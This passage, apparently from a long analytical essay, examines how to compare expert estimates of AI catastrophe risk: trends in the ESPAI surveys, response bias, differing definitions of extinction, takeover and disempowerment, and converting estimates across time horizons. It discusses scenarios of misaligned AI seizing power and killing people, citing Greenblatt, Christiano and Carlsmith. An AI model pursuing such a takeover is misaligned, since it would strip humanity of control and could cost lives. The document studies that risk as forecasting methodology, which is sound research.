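A change in who took the survey does not fully explain this. The people who answered the direct question were random subsets of respondents, and nearly all of them would have answered the general question too. If less worried people had joined in 2023, both averages should have fallen. Something about the general question, or its place in the survey, seems to have contributed.

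One possible explanation is the question's format. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to the middle ones leaves less for the extremes. Grace and colleagues report that the means for both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" fell slightly. Researchers in 2023 thus appear to have expected a less dramatic future, which is not the same as a safer one. Respondents to the direct question give only one probability, so their answers can't show this kind of shift.

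Earlier questions in the survey may also have affected the answers. In 2023 the organisers added questions about eleven worrying scenarios, including misinformation, worsening inequality and authoritarian control, and about half of the respondents saw these before the general question. Someone who has just thought about deepfakes may put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". The organisers have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could test this conjecture by comparing the respondents who saw the scenarios first with those who did not.

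The 2022 survey also had a lower completion rate, 73% compared with 95% in 2023, and only 559 of its 738 respondents answered the general question. If the other 179 were less worried about AI, the published mean of 14% is too high. But even if all of them had answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. Dropout can therefore explain at most about two thirds of the fall, and probably much less.

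### What a median of 5% can hide

People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, and the answers cluster at 5% and 10%. In 2023, about 42% of respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, about 20% put it at 5% or slightly higher, and 38% put it at 10% or higher. The median was therefore 5%. It would have dropped below 5% if another 8% of all respondents had answered below 5%, and reached 10% if another 12% had answered 10% or higher.

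The median was more sensitive to small changes in 2022, when 48% of respondents gave estimates of 10% or higher. If just over 2% of respondents had raised their estimates to 10%, the median would have doubled. The share at 10% or higher then fell by ten points, but the median did not change.

In 2023, 47% of those asked directly about AI advances gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Among those asked about control, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. The second median is twice the first because the share answering at least 10% was just over half instead of just under.

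The constant 5% is therefore decent evidence against a large change in researchers' opinions, but it does little to rule out a moderate one. Other answers suggest that opinion did move after 2016. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68% (the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 10 to 28 points), and it reached 70% in 2023.

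The surveys can also show rapid changes. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. The change affects the risk by any fixed date, but the general question assumes that HLMI arrives at some point, without specifying when, and the answers to it did not rise as the forecast date moved closer.

### Did the wider pool change the answers?

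The expansion to six venues in 2023 could have changed the results by changing who was surveyed. Grace and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

A rough calculation supports the check. If the researchers from the original venues had stayed at a mean of 14% for "extremely bad" outcomes, the remaining 42% of participants would have needed a mean of about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%, and a difference that large would have stood out.

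Non-response bias is harder to rule out. The response rate was 15% and the mean answer was 16.2%, so without assumptions about the people who did not answer, the mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from about 2% to 87%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the case for the survey has to rest on what the organisers know about the non-respondents. They looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who work in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented, as were people in Asia, to a lesser extent.

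These gaps matter only if the missing groups think differently. Academics and industry researchers had the same median on extinction, 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe, so if anything the under-representation of the Asian-educated group makes the published figures too low. These comparisons can't show whether people who responded differ in opinion from people with the same job, gender and region who didn't.

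The organisers tried to check for this selection bias by asking respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who said "very little" or "a little" had a median of 5% on the direct question, the same as respondents overall. People who have given a subject little thought are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm about it, so alarmed volunteers cannot explain why the median is at least 5%.

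Interest may still make a difference despite the equal medians. When many respondents answer 5%, the median can hide a gap between groups, just as it can between years. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, and an excess of them could raise the overall mean without changing the overall median. It is also unclear whether worry leads people to think about AI or thinking about AI leads them to worry.

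Comparisons should leave out one result from the 2023 preprint by Grace and colleagues, because two tables in its appendix contradict each other. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. That would put the first group's median above 10%, but the other table lists it as 5%.

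### Dietterich's objection and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the questions themselves. He told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that many of them came from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He also pointed out that some questions ask respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

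The second point has some merit as a criticism of the general question. In 2023 respondents could skip every question but one, apparently this one. A researcher who thinks HLMI is a fantasy had to enter five numbers adding up to 100% about its consequences or leave the survey. But the assumption that HLMI will exist does not explain why the estimates are so high, because the direct question omits it and still has medians of 5% and 10%. Nor can the assumption alone explain a change over time, because it was present in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

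Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered other criticisms in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She does not think the survey dwells on extinction. The half of respondents who saw the everyday scenarios saw them before extinction was mentioned even as an example, and the direct question about it comes at the end. That answers part of Dietterich's first point, but it leaves open whether asking people about a remote disaster raises the probability they give it.

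On skipped questions, Grace replies that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and that even the least-answered question got responses from 90%. On dropout, she imagines the worst case, in which the 5% who left early were the least concerned of all, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45th percentile, which is also 5%, because many respondents gave the same answer. The argument would be much weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish.

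Grace does not regard a response rate of 15% as low. Hamilton (2003) analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, whose survey of AI researchers included an open question about risk, received about 50% more responses than ESPAI, but from only 4% of the people they contacted.

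Some researchers may recognise the organisers and guess what the survey will ask about. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. She could not distinguish any pattern in the response rates from noise, although she says it was not a careful experiment. She accepts that people who work on existential safety are probably keener than others to take part. But there can't be many of them, because only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought.

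People may also decline the survey on principle. In 2024 the organisers invited people who declined to explain why, and two of the twelve who did said they partly wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to estimate anything, but their answers show that some people refuse because of their opinions. If those who refuse are mostly sceptics, the published estimates are too high.

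Another criticism is that people who write 5% may really mean something minuscule. This worry gained support when members of the public gave drastically lower answers in an experiment that showed them example odds. Grace finds this hard to believe of AI researchers, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She is more worried about which outcomes the respondents have in mind. The direct question covers both extinction and severe disempowerment, and some written comments mention disasters other than extinction, so newspapers that report a 5% chance of extinction may be describing an answer to a broader question.

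Most of these exchanges concern whether 5% is the right level. For the trend, the main concern is a bias that grew or shrank between surveys. The subject became famous between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the organisers' results had received a lot of press, so more of the people invited in 2023 could have guessed what the survey was about. If that had drawn in more people who were worried about AI, the averages should have risen, but one fell and the others hardly moved.

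### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a separate survey from the long gap between ESPAI's first two rounds. They wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 replies (20%). Most of the survey ran in September and October 2019, with a corrected questionnaire the following March for people whose version was missing some questions because of a technical error. They used ESPAI's general question with the same five outcomes.

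The median for "extremely bad" was 2% and the mean was 7%. Adding this result to the series gives medians of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. A fairly small shift in answers could produce that dip, so it doesn't necessarily show that researchers became much less worried in the late 2010s and then more worried again. Many respondents answer exactly 5%, and the median falls below 5% once more than half answer less than that. Even in 2023, when the median was 5%, 42% of respondents gave a lower number.

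The question also differed slightly. Most of the 2019 respondents read a definition of "human-level" machine intelligence, rather than ESPAI's definition of HLMI. It described a machine that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This machine is less capable than the one ESPAI describes, so it may seem less dangerous. The 2019 questionnaire also covered ethics, governance and immigration, so respondents had other topics in mind when they answered.

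Zhang and colleagues themselves consider their results consistent with those from 2016. They turned each person's five probabilities into a score from −2 (certainly extremely bad) to +2 (certainly extremely good). The average rose from 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). The score did not differ significantly between people who read the old definition of HLMI and those who read the new one, which weakens the case for blaming the definition.

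The 2019 survey is best kept outside the main series, but it casts some doubt on the 2022 result. The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 7% in 2019, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, and the 2022 survey had the worst dropout. The fall from 2022 to 2023 may partly have been a return to normal after an unusual year, though this is only a suspicion because the 2019 survey used a different definition.

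Zhang and colleagues also re-contacted all 352 respondents from 2016, which no ESPAI report has done. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched to their earlier forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. Among those 49, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the shift could be random. A comparison of the 2016 respondents with the 2019 ones, who were mostly different people, showed a move of only two years, from 2058 to 2060.

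A similar comparison of catastrophe estimates would have been useful, but Zhang and colleagues combined the re-contacted and new respondents, 373 people in all, in every analysis of HLMI's impact. The 2% therefore cannot show whether anyone who answered 5% in 2016 had since become less worried.

### The 2024 results and the survey of November 2026

In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", and those words were still on the AI Impacts page in June 2026. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026, which suggests that nothing newer was available. The published series therefore appears to stop in October 2023, before most of the AI progress that people now cite as a reason for alarm.

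The survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 found majority support for slowing or stopping frontier AI. That headline result is a policy preference, not a probability, so it can't extend the series of catastrophe estimates. A person can want a pause at a 2% risk of disaster, or oppose one at 20% because they think it wouldn't work.

In 2023 ESPAI's organisers asked a related question about what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Because the questions differ, comparing the 35% with "more than half" does not by itself show that support for a slowdown has risen sharply.

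The two questions differ in ways that could produce such a gap. The ESPAI answers did not include "stopping", and respondents were told to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about falling behind a competitor. ESPAI's question also covered AI progress as a whole, whereas the later result concerns frontier development, which only a handful of companies do. A researcher could want frontier development to slow down and other AI work to speed up.

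The original publication behind Sandle's report remains untraced. The survey's exact wording, its organiser, the number of people invited and how they were chosen are therefore unknown, and most of its row on the recording sheet is blank. If the organiser reused ESPAI's questions on a similar pool, the survey could become the first new point in the series since 2023.

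## Adjusting for different definitions of catastrophe

The ESPAI questions with fixed wording give a compiler a few data points. Almost every other estimate refers to a slightly different event, so before adding one to the series, the compiler needs to know how its event relates to the one in the ESPAI questions. If one event can't happen without the other, it can't be the more probable of the two, and knowing this is sometimes enough for a comparison. The definitions alone don't show which event is more probable when either can happen without the other.

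### Which outcomes imply which

| Outcome | What must also be true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Most people have died; an existential catastrophe has happened | Whether AI took power first |
| Death of most people | None of the other outcomes | Whether the survivors recover, and who governs them |
| AI takeover | Humanity is disempowered, permanently if the takeover lasts | Whether anyone dies |
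| Permanent disempowerment | None of the other outcomes | Whether anyone dies, and whether the future is bad |
| Existential catastrophe | None of the other outcomes | Whether anyone dies, and whether AI is in charge |
| "Extremely bad" effect (ESPAI) | None of the other outcomes | Nearly everything, since extinction is only an example |

Extinction is a narrower definition than the death of most people, so nobody can consistently think it likelier. Either extinction or AI takeover could be the likelier of the two, because each can happen without the other. A terrorist group could kill everyone with a virus that an AI system helped to design, even if no AI held power, and an AI could take power without killing anyone.

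Takeover has no standard definition either. In 2023, Paul Christiano used the word for a world governed by AI systems after people failed to build AI that shares their values or cares much about helping them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a stricter definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He requires misaligned AIs to seize effectively all power, and he excludes power they gain by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. A slow handover through honest trade could therefore count as a takeover under Christiano's definition but not under Greenblatt's.

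People disagree most about the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treats it as a separate step with its own probability:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5% by 2070.

Carlsmith's first five probabilities multiply to 5.4%, his estimate of the chance that roughly all humans are permanently disempowered. Multiplying by the last, the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, gives 5.1%. (He later raised this total to over 10%.) Carlsmith considers disempowerment very likely to be a catastrophe, but some of the safety leaders polled in 2026 thought that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, also lists disempowerment and catastrophe as separate premises. Its premises are unconditional,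 so their probabilities can't be multiplied in the same way as Carlsmith's, each of which assumes the earlier premises.

"Loss of control" may mean something much milder than catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that losing control of AI would not necessarily be catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet. Anyone compiling estimates should record whether each one refers to losing control of some AI systems or of humanity's future.

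### Christiano's figures from one day in 2023

Christiano's April 2023 post shows how much one person's estimates can differ when only the outcome being estimated changes. He defined "powerful AI" as AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| … by systems that humans build | 15% |
| … by smarter systems that those systems build later | 7% |
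| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of a takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. The total for mass death is 20%, but 11 percentage points of that come from takeover and are already in the 22%. Adding the full 20% instead of the 9% would count those 11 points twice and give 57%.

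If a compiler took three figures from Christiano's post and listed them as 46% for 2023, 22% for 2024 and 11% for 2025, his estimate would seem to have fallen by about three quarters in two years. In the reverse order, it would seem to have quadrupled. Nobody would make this mistake with a single post, but it can easily happen when one interviewer asks about takeover and the next asks about deaths.

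Comparing estimates of the same outcome can also shrink an apparent disagreement. One reader replied that they put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The two estimates were closer than the reader had thought.

Even this list left two points unclear. When readers asked, Christiano explained that "most" meant more than half, and that he had treated mass death without a takeover as roughly the same as extinction when he added up the 46%.

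### Converting takeover into extinction

An estimate of one outcome can be turned into an estimate of another if the compiler knows how often the first leads to the second:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction by other AI routes)

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, estimated about a 35% chance of AI takeover in the next ten years. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow, and Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at around 25%. Using Greenblatt's figure, the first term is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%.

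The 9% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and causes human extinction within 300 years of the takeover, the window Greenblatt uses. A takeover in 2035 could therefore count even if extinction came as late as 2335. The chance that both happen within ten years can't be higher than 9% and may be much lower.

Greenblatt also expects about half of all living people to die if AI takes over. Multiplying that by the 35% chance of takeover gives an expected loss of 17.5% of the population, which isn't the same as a 17.5% chance that most people die. An expected loss of one half, for example, could mean that half the population is certain to die, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does.

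Greenblatt's 25% comes from three sources. Industrial expansion by the AIs, which could boil the oceans or strip the biosphere, contributes about 15 points. The takeover itself adds roughly 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people add 4. His total is not higher because he thinks even a very faint concern for humans might be enough for the AIs to keep them alive. Doing so would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. He thinks such a concern is about 85% likely. A commenter on the post accepted the reasoning but put that likelihood at no more than 10–15%, which accounts for much of the difference between their estimates.

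In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin praises Greenblatt's work but expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would fight the AI, which would then either lose or exterminate them. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny captive group, and an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people. If those two outcomes cover all the takeovers he expects, the chance of near-total death given a takeover is 29 / 37, or about 78%. Multiplying this by Shlegeris's 35% would give 27% instead of 9%, although the 27% includes cases in which a few humans survive.

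A conversion factor is therefore an opinion, and the compiler should take it from the person whose estimate is being converted. Borrowing a factor from somebody else, as in the Levin example, produces a number that neither person holds. Christiano's list includes the figures needed to convert his own estimate. He gives a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people, so his conversion factor is 50%. Adding his 9% for mass death without a takeover to the 11% gives his 20% total for mass death.

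The same problem affects estimates from groups. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

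| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Major population decline, very low well-being or extinction from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Between the first two rows, the sceptics' median rises about eightfold and the concerned experts' by a factor of 1.6, so no single conversion factor would fit both groups. The two groups nearly agree in the last row, but that row also covers a far longer period, so the broader outcome can't fully explain the agreement.

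Greenblatt objected that the organisers' definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. In the typical takeover he imagines, the economy booms and some humans survive. The organisers answered that they had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but had struggled to find criteria for deciding whether humanity's long-term potential was gone.

### Misaligned AI, or misuse and war as well?

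The last term in the formula, extinction by other AI routes, is easy to forget because many people mean only misaligned AI when they give a p(doom). One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defines p(doom) as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and puts it at 2.6%, but gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. This writer could appear in a list of estimates at 2.6% or, if the two outcomes don't overlap, at nearly 11%.

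In ordinary use, "doom" has a broad meaning. Axios calls it a catch-all for several paths, including bad actors who turn powerful AI into a weapon. Christiano also includes a borderline case in his 20% estimate. He thinks AI could speed up change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, though he wouldn't describe that as dying from AI.

Summaries often drop or add a limit on the cause of a catastrophe. A 2021 survey of 75 safety and governance researchers found a median estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe "due to AI". The organisers counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including futures in which humanity survives but poor use of AI leaves it permanently and drastically short of its potential. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* presented the result as a roughly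 10% chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction, which narrows both the cause and the outcome.

### A poll on the meaning of doom

A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from mass suffering to a bloodless AI takeover that improves everyone's life but stops humans from settling space. Between these were extinction and a thousand survivors kept on a space station. In another option, near the mild end, humans stay in control and become much richer but much less equal.

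About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Far fewer gave probabilities. Among those who did, the median probability, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe. A typical respondent's p(doom) was therefore about 15%, and would have been nearer 30% if it had included disempowerment.

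The choice of definition mattered far more for one participant, who gave 15% to catastrophe and 60% to disempowerment without mass death, and considered even the bloodless, benevolent takeover to be doom. Their p(doom) was about 75% by that definition and 15% by the majority's. The poll shows that people who use the term every day haven't agreed on a meaning, though a sample of 21 forum readers can't show how common each meaning is among AI researchers. An undefined p(doom) shouldn't be included in a series until someone finds out what the forecaster meant.

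### Using bounds when there is no conversion factor

Most people never say how likely one outcome is given another. The compiler can still set bounds, because an outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Someone who puts existential catastrophe at 20% must put extinction at 20% or less, and someone who puts extinction at 20% must put existential catastrophe at 20% or more.

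Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, estimates of the two can sometimes show that a researcher changed her mind. Suppose that in 2022 she gives 10% for extinction, and in 2025 she gives 6% for existential catastrophe, with the same cause and period. Her 2025 estimate for extinction can be at most 6%, so it has fallen. If her second answer had been 15%, her estimate for extinction could have been anywhere from 0% to 15%, and the comparison would not show whether it had changed. If she had started with 10% for existential catastrophe and later given 15% for extinction, her estimate for existential catastrophe must have risen. The direction is certain only when the number moves the opposite way from what the new definition alone would produce.

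Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, uses bounds of this kind. He estimates risks from collections of past events that might resemble an AI takeover or extinction, and gets a much higher figure for AI controlling the world than for human extinction. He reasons that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two. The lower bound is sound, but the upper bound assumes that every existential catastrophe involves AI controlling the world, which excludes a permanent human dictatorship that relies on obedient AI.

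AI Impacts applies the same logic to the ESPAI questions. If one random group gives a median of at least 5% for the next 100 years, and another gives at least 5% for a specific cause, the whole population should put the risk from any cause at any time at 5% or more.

### Groups that break the rule

That argument assumes that the groups' answers follow the ordering, but in ESPAI the narrower question, about inability to control AI, got higher answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that this might be due to noise or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story likelier than a vague one because it fits their picture of how things go. Grace (2022) called the result weird and pointed out that different people had answered each version.

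In 2022, the 4.8-point difference between the means could reasonably be attributed to noise, because with about 150 people in each group the 95% interval ran from −0.6 to +10.2. In 2023 the groups were larger and the interval was +0.9 to +5.5, so the wording itself probably raised the answers. Some respondents may have found the story more vivid, and some may have read the question as "if humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would naturally get a higher number.

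The two 2021 surveys of safety researchers show a much larger reversal. The median was 10% in the 75-person survey, which used a very broad definition, and 30% in the 44-person survey, which was about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. The second median was still 26% after excluding Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff and respondents who gave no affiliation. The broader definition should have produced the higher figure, so adjusting for it widens the gap. The gap must come from differences in the wording, the answer format or the respondents.

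### Do survey respondents notice the definition?

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to their direct questions as "mostly consistent". The medians are also close to the 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, so the researchers suggest that most people who feared such an outcome had extinction or similar disempowerment in mind. If they are right, compilers can worry less about definitions, at least for this survey.

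Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that it raises human extinction without specifying a mechanism and that its scenarios are unclear about what the AI could do and when. On this view, answers that barely change are a bad sign, because people without a definite event in mind may be reporting a general level of worry, and 5% is a convenient way to express it.

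A more charitable explanation may be that some respondents expect these outcomes to occur together. One critic of the forum poll argued that most of its middle scenarios were unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Someone who believes this should give nearly the same number for takeover, disempowerment and extinction. But this belief can't explain why a narrower question would get a higher estimate.

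The means are harder to reconcile with the claim of consistency. In 2023, respondents gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, even though nearly everyone asked about extinction or disempowerment had also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps some of them consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, in which case the definitions matter a great deal. The different answer formats may also contribute to the gap.

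Specialists show a similar pattern. Respondents to the 75-person survey gave similar probabilities to very different scenarios, from a superintelligence seizing control to people doing harm with AI. Astral Codex Ten called this surprising, because ordinary misuse could happen well before anything more exotic. The respondents may have been uncertain, or they may have started from an overall level of concern and divided it among the scenarios.

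The stable medians support the claim that a typical AI researcher sees a real risk of a terrible outcome. They give little reason to treat the questions as interchangeable, because a change of wording can raise the mean by about three percentage points even when it narrows the definition.

A compiler should not apply one person's conversion factor to a survey. Applying Greenblatt's 25% to ESPAI's 5% for extinction or disempowerment would give about 1% for extinction alone, but this assumes that the respondents meant takeover and shared his view of what follows it. Until a survey asks the same people about each outcome separately, the compiler should report the 5% as an estimate for extinction or disempowerment.

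## Adjusting for different time horizons and conditions

Two estimates of the same disaster aren't comparable if one covers the next ten years and the other covers the rest of the century. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a decade, while the 25% from the 2026 safety leaders runs to 2100. Because Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period, it could easily reflect greater worry despite being smaller.

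The table shows how an estimate with each kind of horizon should change as years pass without a catastrophe, if the forecaster's view of the danger stays the same.

| Horizon | If the danger is the same every year | If the danger comes with very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date ("by 2100") | Shrinks slowly | Stays level until the AI arrives, then falls |
| Rolling period ("within the next decade") | Stays the same | Rises as the AI gets closer, then falls |
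| Open-ended ("ever") | Always 100% | Stays level until the AI arrives, then falls |

Rolling estimates are the most likely to mislead anyone looking for a trend. Suppose a forecaster decided in 2008 that very capable AI would arrive in the early 2030s and would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe. Asked about the next decade, this forecaster should have answered 0% in 2008 and 10% in 2026, even though their view hadn't changed.

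### Converting at a constant hazard

The simplest way to convert an estimate from one period to another is to assume that the hazard rate, h, is the same every year. Divide a period of T years into n short slices. The chance of catastrophe in each slice is about hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT). The probability of a catastrophe within T years is therefore

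P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT),

and a compiler who has P and wants the hazard can use h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives a yearly version of the same formula. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance over a century is 63.4%. The paper also describes two shortcuts people take instead. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

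The 2008 Oxford conference's median estimate was 5% by 2100. Over 92 years, that implies a constant hazard of −ln(0.95) / 92, or about 0.056% a year. At the same hazard, the risk over the 74 years left in 2026 is 1 − exp(−0.00056 × 74), or about 4%. A participant who still says 5% in 2026 has in effect raised their yearly hazard by about a quarter, so "by 2100" estimates can stay flat even when people have become more worried.

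The same formula converts a 10% risk per decade into a risk by 2100. With 7.4 decades left, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all of them is 0.9^7.4, or about 46%, so the risk by 2100 is about 54%. Conversely, a 25% risk by 2100 converts to a risk of 1 − 0.75^(1/7.4), or about 4%, per decade.

Converting between time horizons hardly changes an estimate when they are nearly the same length. Toby Ord's 10% covers the 100 years from 2020, and at a constant hazard it becomes about 8% for the 80 years to 2100. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, rightly warns that Ord's later end date is one reason not to compare his estimate directly with the tournament's, but the extra 20 years explain very little of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

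### When the danger arrives with the technology

Assuming a constant risk each year makes sense for asteroid strikes, but not for AI if, as many forecasters think, the danger is concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. On this view, earlier systems are too weak to take over, and some years after the capable ones arrive, people will have either kept control or lost it. The risk by 2100 may then be only slightly higher than a 10% risk over the next decade.

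A constant hazard also implies that catastrophe will eventually happen, since the probability of survival, exp(−hT), approaches zero as T grows. An open-ended estimate below 100% therefore implies that the hazard will fall at some point. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 75 safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2021 gave a median estimate of about 10% overall and about 5% for the next 50 years. Taken at face value, those medians leave only about five percentage points for the period after 2071.

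Converting an estimate to a longer time horizon by assuming a constant hazard can go badly wrong. Paul Christiano's estimates from September 2026 were 4% over one year and 15% over three. Extending the 15% to 2100 at a constant hazard gives 98%, far above the roughly 50% he has given for a ruined future. His hazard isn't constant even within the three years, because the two estimates imply that it rises from about 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two.

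Participants in the 2022 tournament gave forecasts for three dates, which show roughly how much danger they saw in each period. The table gives yearly hazards for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI, and for extinction (which the organisers defined to include a population below 5,000). These hazards are calculated from the medians that Hadshar reports.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
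|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mass death | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, mass death | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.003% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |

The yearly hazard peaks between 2030 and 2050 and then declines in every row except the superforecasters' extinction row, where it keeps rising. The median at each date may come from a different forecaster, so these trends need not reflect any one person's views. Extrapolating from the 2030 figures alone, with a constant hazard, would put the experts' risk of mass death by 2100 at about 3% instead of 12%, and the superforecasters' at about 0.1% instead of 2.13%.

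The 2023 adversarial collaboration is a more extreme case. The concerned experts gave a 40% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years. If the yearly risk were constant, that would imply only about a 4% chance by 2100, yet they gave existential catastrophe alone a 20% chance by then. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as concentrating its probability before 2100, and the sceptics as spreading theirs more evenly over the millennium.

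A compiler who doesn't know how a forecaster spreads the risk over time should convert the estimate under both assumptions and report the results as a range. Hubinger's figure, treated as exactly 10%, becomes 10% by 2100 if all the danger lies in the next decade and 54% if the hazard is constant. The safety leaders' 25% by 2100 becomes 4% to 25% for the next decade. Each original figure lies within the range calculated from the other, so the two figures give no reason to think that Hubinger is more or less worried than the median safety leader.

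Only one end of each range is a logical limit. The risk by 2100 can't be lower than the risk in the next decade, but it can be higher than 54% if the hazard rises over time, as the tournament's experts expected. Likewise, the risk in the next decade can't exceed 25%, but it could be well under 4%.

One more question would narrow the range considerably: "If there has been no AI catastrophe by 2036, how likely is one between then and 2100?" If someone gives 10% for the first decade and answers 5% to this question, their total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If they answer 20%, their total is 28%. The constant-hazard figure of 54% requires an answer of 49%, and few people who expect the danger to pass would answer that high.

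It would also help to ask when the forecaster expects very capable AI. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, that could be because the AI turned out to be safe or because nobody has built it yet. The same person might see very little remaining danger in the first case and a lot in the second.

### Estimates that assume AI arrives

Expectations about when AI will arrive can also change an estimate. If only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, then

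P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given advanced AI by T).

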